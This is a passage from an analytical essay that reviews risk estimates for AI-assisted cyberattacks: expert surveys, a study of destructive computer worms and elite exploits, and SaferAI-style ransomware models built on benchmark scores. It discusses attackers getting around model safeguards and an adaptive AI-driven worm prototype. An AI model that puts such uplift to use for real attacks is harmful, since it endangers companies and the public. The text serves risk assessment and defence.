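The range of harms probably matters more. Saeri and colleagues' category includes autonomous weapons used in wars as well as biological attacks and hacking. An event can also count because of its financial cost alone, and the damage doesn't have to come from a single attack. If AI-enabled cybercrime cost $20 billion a year for five years, some respondents might reasonably have counted the total as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. This left a gap between "severe"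 losses of up to $10 billion and "catastrophic" losses of over $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct option.

The mean can also be higher than most of the experts' estimates. If five experts answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 68%, the mean would be 21% and the median 10%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, so the mean and median are likely to differ for those outcomes.

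The choice of experts could have raised the figure further. The experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do. They had good reason to ask specialists, since few generalists could compare 24 kinds of AI risk, but they had no record of the specialists' accuracy. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for catastrophes that killed at least 800 million people.

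The survey is more useful for ranking risks, its stated purpose, than for calculating an expected loss. The experts put weapons and cyberattacks near the top both when estimating severity and when naming their greatest concerns. But the survey combines state weapons programmes, lone attackers and criminal hackers in a single figure, so readers can't tell which group AI would help most, or whether AI would make any of them more willing to attack.

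## Computer worms and the number of people willing to release one

In their study of computer worms, Halstead and Righetti estimate willingness separately from capability for five classes of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Worms, which copy themselves from one computer to another, suit this approach because amateurs used to release them often, so there is some record of what people did when they were able to launch such an attack.

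Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers, and count only the economic damage.

### Two attacks from one leak

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later, North Korean hackers used some of them in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a security researcher triggered an off switch the hackers had left in the code. In late June, Russia used the leaked tools in NotPetya, a worm aimed at Ukraine. It infected around 670,000 machines, about a quarter of them outside Ukraine, including some at Russian companies.

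Halstead and Righetti base their $10 billion estimate for NotPetya mainly on an academic study that added $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms to $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down those firms' supply chains. They found no rigorous estimate for WannaCry and put its cost at $1 billion to $4 billion.

Only two data-damaging worms cost $1 billion or more in the 16 years from 2009 to 2025, a base rate of about 13% a year. Losses over the same period were $11 billion, or about $700 million a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion.

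Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If worms arrived independently, the 95% interval would run from one every 66 years to about one every two years. These two weren't independent, because both depended on the same leak, and counting them as one event would halve the base rate to about 6%. If AI could write tools as good as the stolen ones, attackers would no longer have to wait for a leak.

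### Why amateurs stopped

Most of the evidence about amateurs is old. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms that the researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individuals released or probably released eight of those, including ILOVEYOU, which reached about 50 million machines. Criminal groups released two of the other four, in 2007 and 2008, and states released the last two in 2017.

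Halstead and Righetti argue that amateurs still wanted to release large worms but could no longer do it. Most early worms spread by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a new email filter. That year it also began issuing regular patches, explicitly because of worms. A change to Windows XP's update settings in 2004 raised the share of users with up-to-date machines from 5% to 90%. Writing malicious software also became more work. The ILOVEYOU worm took two weeks to write, while in one study's sample the average program took about one month of a person's time in 2000 and ten months by 2018.

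This is good evidence that worms became harder to make, but not that as many people would still like to release one that destroys data. Only two of the 13 early worms damaged files. Most of the others clogged networks, sent spam or knocked particular websites offline, and some of their creators seem to have wanted mainly to show off. Someone willing to release a worm like that might not want to wipe a hospital's records.

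The 2017 leak was a partial test because anyone could download the tools, yet no amateur caused a major attack with them. Halstead and Righetti think this was because the rest of the worm was still hard to write in the few months before most people had patched their machines. Someone did write EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools, but it did nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down within weeks after press coverage. Halstead and Righetti cite it as evidence that the tools had been the main obstacle. It is also an example of someone getting past that obstacle and choosing not to do damage.

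But the choices of typical hackers matter less than this might suggest, because there are many hackers and a worm needs only one willing author.

### When one person is enough

Halstead and Righetti define a class's willingness as the probability that at least one of its members would release a data-damaging worm in a given year if they could. Suppose a class has N members, and each independently has a probability p of being willing. The chance that one particular member is unwilling is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − p)^N, so:

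willingness of the class = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million hobbyists each have a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of being willing to release a worm, an average of five are willing each year, and the chance that at least one is willing is 99.3%. If each has only a 1 in a million chance, the chance of at least one is still 63%. It drops below 10% only when the individual chance falls to about 1 in 10 million. An analyst who knows very little about hobbyists can therefore be fairly sure that at least one would be willing to attack.

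The measure can't go above 100%, so it hides some changes. If each hobbyist became ten times as willing, 50 people a year would want to release a worm instead of five, but the class's willingness would barely rise. This limit doesn't affect Halstead and Righetti's main results, because they estimate the damage from only the first large worm in a year, but it would matter for estimating how many worms to expect.

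### Willingness in the five classes

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. The willingness figures come from the survey's second wave, which only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered, in December 2025 and January 2026. The numbers of actors are also rough estimates from the survey.

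| Class | Number of actors | Halstead and Righetti | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Experienced teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs and some terrorist groups | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
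| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

For the most capable states, Halstead and Righetti start from NotPetya, the only such attack in 26 years, which implies about 4% a year. These states risk retaliation, and worms are hard to control. Russia hasn't released another, perhaps because NotPetya hurt Russia too. War would make an attack more likely. Forecasting sites put the yearly chance of war between two of these states at 0.4–4%, and Halstead and Righetti assume a 20–50% chance that one of them would then use a worm. Multiplying the two gives a 0.1–2% yearly chance of a wartime worm attack.

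The experts' estimate of 35% is hard to reconcile with this record. The most capable states have probably been able to make destructive worms since 1998. If the yearly chance had been 35% throughout, they would have released worms in about nine of those 26 years. The experts may think that states have become much more aggressive, but with four respondents, one or two unusual answers could also explain the median.

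North Korea has less to fear from a worm that gets out of control because it has few computers connected to the internet. It has already released one, WannaCry, but the ransom accounts received only about $250,000. Its hackers made far more from targeted attacks, stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Would a criminal gang release one?

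The estimates differ most for experienced teams, at 4%, 60% and 90%. Halstead and Righetti chose a low figure mainly because most of these teams want money and have better ways to make it. A worm reaches more victims than a targeted attack, but the team has to negotiate with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones.

A worm that spreads widely also attracts the police. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines, far more than it intended, and drew so much attention that it never used them for a major attack. A gang also risks hitting the country that shelters it. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline, caused a diplomatic incident. Another gang, BlackMatter, avoids certain kinds of target for this reason.

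There are also reasons to choose a higher figure. The class has hundreds of teams, and one reckless team would be enough to release a worm. It includes terrorist groups, which may not care about prosecution, although none is known to have launched a major worm. A gang that wanted a modest attack could also cause a huge one by accident, as Conficker's spread suggests.

The historical record supports the lower figure. Some gangs were very likely able to release a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, but none released one that it expected to do damage across a whole country. If the true figure had been 60% a year, the chance of ten years without such a release would have been about 1 in 10,000. But gangs' motives may have changed since then, because cryptocurrency has made it much easier to collect a ransom.

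Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 4% is less certain than their 90% interval of 2–5% suggests. They rate their confidence in the estimate as low. They also get a higher range, 2–17%, when they scale down the rate of past attacks by individuals to allow for the smaller number of teams.

Respondents may also have paid too little attention to the size of each class. There are roughly 100 individual professionals for every experienced team, so the formula implies that the experts and the superforecasters both consider a single team about 50 times as likely to be willing as a single professional. Halstead and Righetti's figures imply that it is only about twice as likely. Few people would notice this when answering about one class at a time.

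The respondents had read a 16-page background paper, but not Halstead and Righetti's estimates or reasons, and they couldn't discuss their answers with each other. They therefore can't have copied those estimates, as Righetti's reviewers might have done in the epidemic study. But nobody found out whether the arguments about profit and prosecution would have changed the respondents' minds.

### What most attackers lack

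Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to a destructive worm is a single skill, whereas an attack that blacks out much of a power grid requires a large organisation. The skill is making an "elite exploit", their term for a tool that can take control of widely used software on more than 10 million machines without the victims doing anything.

Such tools are rare and expensive. NSA staff reportedly spent nearly a year on the main one in the 2017 leak. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one and usually sell it to governments. If individual hackers could make them, supply would rise and the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 6% chance that an experienced team can make one within a year, while the experts estimate 1% and the superforecasters 25%. All three put the chance at about 95% for the most capable states and close to zero for individuals.

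The attacker also has to write the rest of the worm. Multiplying the median chances of succeeding at both tasks by the median willingness gives a rough yearly probability of an attack from each class, assuming no further progress in AI:

| | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 0.1% | About 0% | Under 0.1% |
| Experienced teams | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
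| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| The most capable states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

These products differ from Halstead and Righetti's published results, because those come from simulations that use the full range of each estimate, but the products still show where people disagree. The base rate of 13% lies between Halstead and Righetti's total and the other two totals. The experts expect most of the attacks to come from the most capable states, while the superforecasters spread them over three classes.

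Halstead and Righetti, like the experts, put the yearly chance of an attack by experienced teams below 0.1%, although their estimates of willingness differ by a factor of 15. That difference hardly matters while few of these teams can make an elite exploit. If AI enabled all of them to make one but didn't help with the rest of the worm, the chance would be about 1.3% on Halstead and Righetti's figures and 3% on the experts'. If AI also enabled all of them to make the rest of the worm, the chance would be 4% and 60%, respectively.

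### If AI supplied the skill

In the survey's main scenario, anyone can download the best AI models, the models have no safeguards, and a study finds that they enable 25% of individual professional hackers to make an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first wave of the survey, in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered a shorter version.

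In this scenario, the median expert's probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%. According to Halstead and Righetti, respondents reasoned that AI would remove the main obstacle for a large group of people who show little restraint. They also thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to do enormous damage by accident, and that the same AI would help stronger groups.

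The experts were people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report, so they may not represent their field. Both the experts and the superforecasters expect AI help to roughly triple the probability, but they disagree about what the probability is without it. The superforecasters' probability with AI help is only slightly above the experts' probability without it.

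The risk model may understate the danger in this scenario. It multiplies the chance that a class is able by the chance that at least one member is willing, which works if everyone in the class has the same skill. Here only a quarter of them do. Putting 25% straight into the model, with Halstead and Righetti's 85% for willingness, gives 21%. But 85% corresponds to an average of about two willing hackers a year. If each has a one-in-four chance of being able, the chance that at least one is both willing and able is 38%. (Both figures ignore the work of writing the rest of the worm, which AI might also make easier.)

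### Expected losses that don't agree

Halstead and Righetti estimated expected losses in several ways, and the answers are far apart:

| Method | Without further AI progress | With the AI skill |
|---|---|---|
| Past attacks | About $1 billion a year | No estimate |
| Risk model, first large worm | No single figure | $1–10 billion a year more |
| Experts' median, all worms in 2026 | $15 billion | $67 billion |
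| Superforecasters' median, all worms in 2026 | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti call the survey's figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because they are at least ten times what past attacks suggest. Smaller worms can't explain the gap, since a few very large attacks should account for most of the damage. The figures also conflict with the respondents' own probabilities of a $10 billion worm, which imply expected losses from the first such worm of only $2.4 billion for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters.

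Very small probabilities of very large losses probably explain much of the excess. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the survey's total is the sum of each probability multiplied by the damage. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds $3–5 billion a year, depending on which point in the range is used. Yet Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst plausible worm today would cause about $150 billion in damage. Few people can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, but the difference here changes the total by billions of dollars.

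The upper limit of $150 billion is uncertain too. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours when it stopped. If it had kept doubling for eight more hours, and damage had grown in proportion, it would have cost about $210 billion. Halstead and Righetti think this kind of calculation overestimates the damage, because people would have disconnected their machines, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They give more weight to a set of worm scenarios from Lloyd's, in which the damage ranges from $85 billion to $193 billion.

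The survey's ratios may be more reliable than its totals, because a mistake that inflates both of a respondent's figures cancels out. Expected losses rise by a factor of 4.5 for the experts and 3.3 for the superforecasters. Applying these ratios to the $1 billion a year in damage from past attacks adds $2.3–3.5 billion a year, which is within the risk model's range. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

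### What AI does for defenders

Halstead and Righetti's risk model assumes that AI gives defenders no benefit, which is unrealistic. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and write patches, so the effect of AI depends on whether attackers or defenders finish first. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to gain at first, because AI can speed up almost every step except getting people to install patches. They guess that 90% of users of common software now install a patch within two weeks to three months, but the remaining 10% can still be a large number of machines. About 400 million machines were vulnerable to WannaCry before Microsoft issued a patch, and a tenth of that is 40 million, more than 170 times as many as the worm infected.

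In the longer run, software companies can use AI to remove flaws before they release a product, an advantage attackers don't have. Halstead and Righetti think defenders would start to benefit from this after 6–12 months, as new software replaces old, but they don't claim to know which side wins overall.

The survey also included questions about two alternatives to releasing the models openly. Under the first, companies keep control of the models, train them to refuse dangerous requests and make the refusals hard to bypass. Under the second, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get unrestricted access for four months, after which anyone can download the models.

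The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but estimates of the size of the effect varied widely. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mostly individuals, because more skilled groups could get around them, or steal a model and sell its services to others. Several doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws, and some thought the later open release would cancel much of the benefit.

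Anthropic has since tried something similar to the second policy. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a differential access programme. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These counts show that defenders were finding more flaws, but not how quickly users installed the patches.

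A company that withholds its model can't control how long the head start lasts, because a competitor may release one that is nearly as good. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, gives the example of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It came out within about two months of the leading models of late 2025 and was competitive with them on some security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren argues that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their own computer. If that happens, the survey's assumption of open release without safeguards will be nearly true whatever Anthropic does.

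### The forecasts that Mythos overtook

When the survey took place, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working attacks. Mythos Preview is much better at the second task. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced working attacks from a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

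Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise in recorded flaws might reflect more spending on finding them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked. For worms, the improvement in exploiting flaws matters more than any improvement in finding them, because exploiting them was the skill that AI had lacked.

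*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a large improvement, mainly in simulated attacks with many steps. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

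Survey respondents had expected the skill in the scenario to arrive much later. The summary of Halstead and Righetti's report gives median forecasts of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, while the body gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider the summary's dates conservative and "think it is difficult to rule out" that a model like Mythos would already meet the scenario's standard if anyone could download it without safeguards.

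Some attacks might not need the scarce skill. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a prototype worm that uses AI to work out how to spread, drawing on the computing power of the machines it infects. They built it in an isolated virtual environment, so it can't infect real computers. An expert told Scientific American that earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions, whereas this one can learn. Halstead and Righetti's model excludes worms that adapt after release, but they acknowledge that such worms might justify a lower capability threshold.

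It is still unclear how much Mythos would help a moderately skilled hacker. No attack Anthropic has described meets every part of the definition of an elite exploit, and the company's results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that much depends on how well people direct such models and check their work.

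On the other hand, Uren describes a hacker with little apparent skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both older than Mythos. Ordinary break-ins like these are much easier than building a destructive worm. The scenario's standard is what a quarter of professional hackers could do in three months. A trial with such hackers, like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in biology, would test this directly.

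## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack and where their numbers come from

Destructive worms are rare, but criminals attack companies with ransomware and phishing emails every day. An analyst can start from the current number of these attacks and estimate how AI would change each part of the total. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in a project led by SaferAI. They also published the full reasoning behind one of the nine models, so readers can check where each of its numbers came from.

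### Six steps and four factors

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking.
2. Break each scenario into factors.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI, which gives a baseline.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that might indicate how much AI would help.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI with a given score on those tests.
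6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

Every scenario has the same four factors:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of successful attacks a year, which is the likelihood. The fourth factor is the impact. Willingness affects both the number of attackers and how often each one tries, and has no separate factor.

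### A ransomware gang without AI

The published example is a gang of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal group. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software flaws. They encrypt the companies' data and also steal it so they can threaten to publish it.

Nobody has counted such gangs, so Murray and colleagues started from a rough estimate of 700 "affiliates", the people and gangs who rent ransomware, and assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those 200 attack companies this small, that 40% of the gangs attacking such companies both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten, with a 90% interval of 1 to 40.

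They estimated the number of attempts in three ways and settled on 200 a year per gang. The estimate based on how many attempts a gang has time for was about 150. The one based on known successes was 350, and the one based on how many ransoms a gang might need to stay motivated was 400. The two higher estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, they would rise to about 550 and 625.

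A larger problem with the 350 is that Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as one person in this estimate but as a whole gang when they count attackers. Some of the data behind the estimate counts successes per affiliate. That data implies about 550 attempts a year if an affiliate is one person, and about 55 if it is a gang. Both figures are outside the paper's 90% interval of 75 to 500.

Murray and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing nine steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, they give a gang a 60% chance of getting in and, once in, a 50% chance of running its software without being blocked. The nine chances multiply to 6.4%.

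A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $815,000, or about $104 million a year. (Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million.)

As a check, they scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover everyone who rents ransomware and got about $600 million a year. That is reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments that the company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. The check gives some support to the total but not to the individual factors, because a model with twice as many attempts and half the chance of success would give the same total.

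### The same gang with AI

Murray and colleagues estimated each factor again for attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025, and for attackers with an AI that could solve every task in the chosen tests. The table uses the most likely value of each factor. The figures for attackers with AI are estimates from language models used in place of experts.

| | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
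|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
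| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 269 | 586 |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Expected annual loss** | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The four combined steps stay the same because Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates where the chance of success was already at least 85%.

With late-2025 AI, the expected loss more than doubles, but the damage per attack rises by only 12%, so most of the increase comes from likelihood. Small gains at five steps multiply to make an attempt 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

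Multiplying the most likely values shows how the model works, but Murray and colleagues warn that it isn't a sound way to estimate the total. Their simulation for late-2025 AI gave a most likely loss of $103 million, with a 90% interval from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Comparing $103 million with the published baseline of $102 million doesn't show whether AI makes a difference, because the baseline is a simple product, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The interval describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so the loss in a single bad year could exceed $1.7 billion.

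### Nine experts with fifty questions each

Murray and colleagues used a form of the Delphi method in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then estimate alone again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Superforecasters led the discussion.

The experts considered only the ransomware scenario described above. They estimated the value each of ten factors would have if the gang had an AI that could solve a particular test task and all easier ones. They did this for five tasks per factor, making 50 estimates in each round, and gave a range of plausible values for each estimate.

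Some of the most useful disagreements were about crime rather than computing. Several experts thought AI would add few gangs because the hardest part of joining the ransomware business isn't technical. For example, LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old published code, though victims might not take a threat from an unknown gang seriously. The experts agreed that AI could save gangs a lot of time, but disagreed about whether gangs would use that time to attack more often, since more attacks might attract the police.

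The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a step with an 80% chance of success can become at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed, while the number of gangs has no such limit. But the experts' estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the test tasks got harder, which suggests real uncertainty about what more capable AI would do.

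An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The experts followed it unevenly, with scores from 0.08 to 0.8 and an average of 0.38. An expert who disagreed with the group could still be right. One expert also gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was three times lower than the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked it.

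### From hacking puzzles to ransom payments

The experts' estimates depended on two benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Cybench consists of about 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, has no ranking, so Murray and colleagues made one with the help of language models and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of it.

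AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so it is awkward to describe a model by the hardest task it can solve. On BountyBench, the best result available came from OpenAI's o3, which solved five of 47 tasks. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total above 113. They therefore treated o3 as an AI that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

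Murray and colleagues also seem to have made a mistake in applying this to the human experts, who had considered only the tasks ranked 3rd, 16th, 31st, 42nd and 47th. Their rule was to use the hardest of these that o3 could solve, which should have been the 3rd. They used the 16th, apparently confusing it with a task from the same program that ranks 13th. This would overstate the experts' estimate for late-2025 AI. But BountyBench's leaderboard didn't yet include newer models, which would understate it.

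The link between the benchmarks and some of the factors is weak. To estimate ransom payments, the experts had to judge what an AI's success at Cybench puzzles implied about its ability to extract money from a company, and many found this hard. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark. The phishing scenario has the largest estimated rise, although neither benchmark tests deception.

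They reply that better evidence is often unavailable. Researchers could run trials that compare attackers with and without AI, but these are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a leading state's spies. Trials can also test only AI that already exists, while experts can estimate what would happen if a future AI solved harder tasks.

That advantage is limited by how hard the tasks are. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of it in late 2025. Models have since become far better at turning flaws into working attacks, as the results for Claude Mythos Preview show, so the late-2025 estimates are out of date. Once an AI solves every task on a benchmark, a later AI that was twice as useful to criminals would get the same estimate.

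### Joining the estimates in a network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Each quantity has a set of probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. If one value becomes known, a computer can update the probabilities of the rest.

In Murray and colleagues' network, the number of attackers, the steps of the attack and the other factors all depend on the AI's benchmark scores. For a given set of scores, the network uses the experts' estimates for an AI of that ability. Each step's chance of success also depends on success at the previous step.

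The simulation uses one expert's answers at a time, which preserves the differences between experts' overall views. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs to make 100 attempts each, and another expects 40 gangs to make 400 each. Their totals are 1,000 and 16,000 attempts, which average 8,500. Averaging each factor first would give 25 gangs making 250 attempts each, or only 6,250 in total, because it separates each expert's estimate of gangs from their estimate of attempts.

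### Results for the nine scenarios

With late-2025 AI, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven scenarios:

| Attack | Attackers | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect a company's payments | Amateurs | Largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Rise |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Rise |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Gangs of about ten | Rise |
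| Ransomware against smaller companies | Gangs of about ten | Rise |
| Ransomware against large companies | Gangs of about ten | Fall |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading state-level hackers | Rise |
| Sabotage of a multi-state power company | Leading state-level hackers | Rise |
| Theft of weapons designs | Top units of leading states | Fall |

The factor that contributes most to the change differs among the nine models. To compare factors, Murray and colleagues use logarithms, so that a doubling in any factor counts equally. For the ransomware gang with late-2025 AI, using the most likely values, the higher chance of success accounts for 57% of the rise, the number of gangs for 21%, damage for 13% and attempts per gang for 8%. The order is different in other scenarios, though attempts per attacker are never the largest factor.

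It is also unclear whether AI helps weaker attackers more than stronger ones. Amateur phishing had the largest rise, but the other scenarios showed no consistent pattern.

### Language models in place of experts

Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Repeating the process for the others would have taken too much of the experts' time, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked for an estimate from each one's point of view. A human expert then checked for implausible answers.

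The model's estimates could be compared with the human experts' in only one scenario. There, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so if two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. The experts estimated a much larger rise in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

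The model's five answers were also closer together than the nine experts' answers. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because one model gave all five answers in different roles and may have made the same mistake in each. The model sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions stated that this AI could solve the easier ones too.

The two scenarios where risk fell are the clearest reason for caution about the model's estimates. One cause Murray and colleagues found was that the model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes some very large values. The model's output also included another possible explanation, that current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

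They calculate averages as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million, with a range from zero to $20 million, so the average is $4 million. If the model then estimates a most likely value of $1.1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $3 million, the average falls to $1.3 million. The estimated risk drops by two-thirds even though the most likely value rose. The same effect could have reduced the estimated rise in the other scenarios.

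Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first, and that publishing numbers lets critics identify exactly what they dispute. The second point is convincing, because nobody could have found the confusion over affiliates in a report that only called the risk "high". The case for using the comparisons is weaker, because if the way uncertainty is expressed in the model can turn a rise into a fall, it can also change which scenario ranks first.

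### When crime pays better

The simulation treats the factors as independent once the AI's ability is known, so it leaves out the extra attackers that more profitable attacks should attract.

In the ransomware example, a gang without AI collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms (200 × 6.4% × $165,000). With late-2025 AI, it would collect about $4.7 million. The estimated number of gangs using this attack rises only from 10 to 12, even though the baseline assumes that about 200 gangs of this size exist and that most of them choose other targets or methods. If ten more of them had a reason to switch to this attack, they could do so without any new ability, and its expected loss would nearly double.

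Losses from cybercrime as a whole would rise by less, because the gangs that switched would give up other cybercrime. Victims would also respond to heavier losses, for example by keeping better backups, and the gangs might run out of easy targets. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards, and suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that attackers can do so once safeguards improve.

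Experts may have allowed for some of these reactions when they estimated the number of gangs, but we can't tell from the model whether they did. A useful check would be to ask the same experts to estimate the total loss directly. A large gap between their estimate and the model's result would suggest that the separate factors leave out something important.

### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

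Murray and colleagues use their network to estimate a loss from a benchmark score. It can't calculate other quantities, such as the probability that a gang succeeds at one step given that it succeeded at a much later one. If the police discovered that ransomware attacks had doubled, someone would have to revise the estimates by hand.

A month later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, proposed networks that would use many kinds of evidence and update continually. In their case study of AI-assisted phishing, they break the problem into measurable parts and describe how to combine them into an estimate of risk.

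An invented example shows how updating works. Suppose a network gives a 20% chance that AI has doubled the success of phishing. There would be 2,000 successful attacks a year if it has and 1,000 if it hasn't, so the expected number is 1,200. A trial then finds that people fall for AI-written emails unusually often, a result that is three times as likely if AI has doubled phishing's success. The probability rises to 43%:

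(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.43

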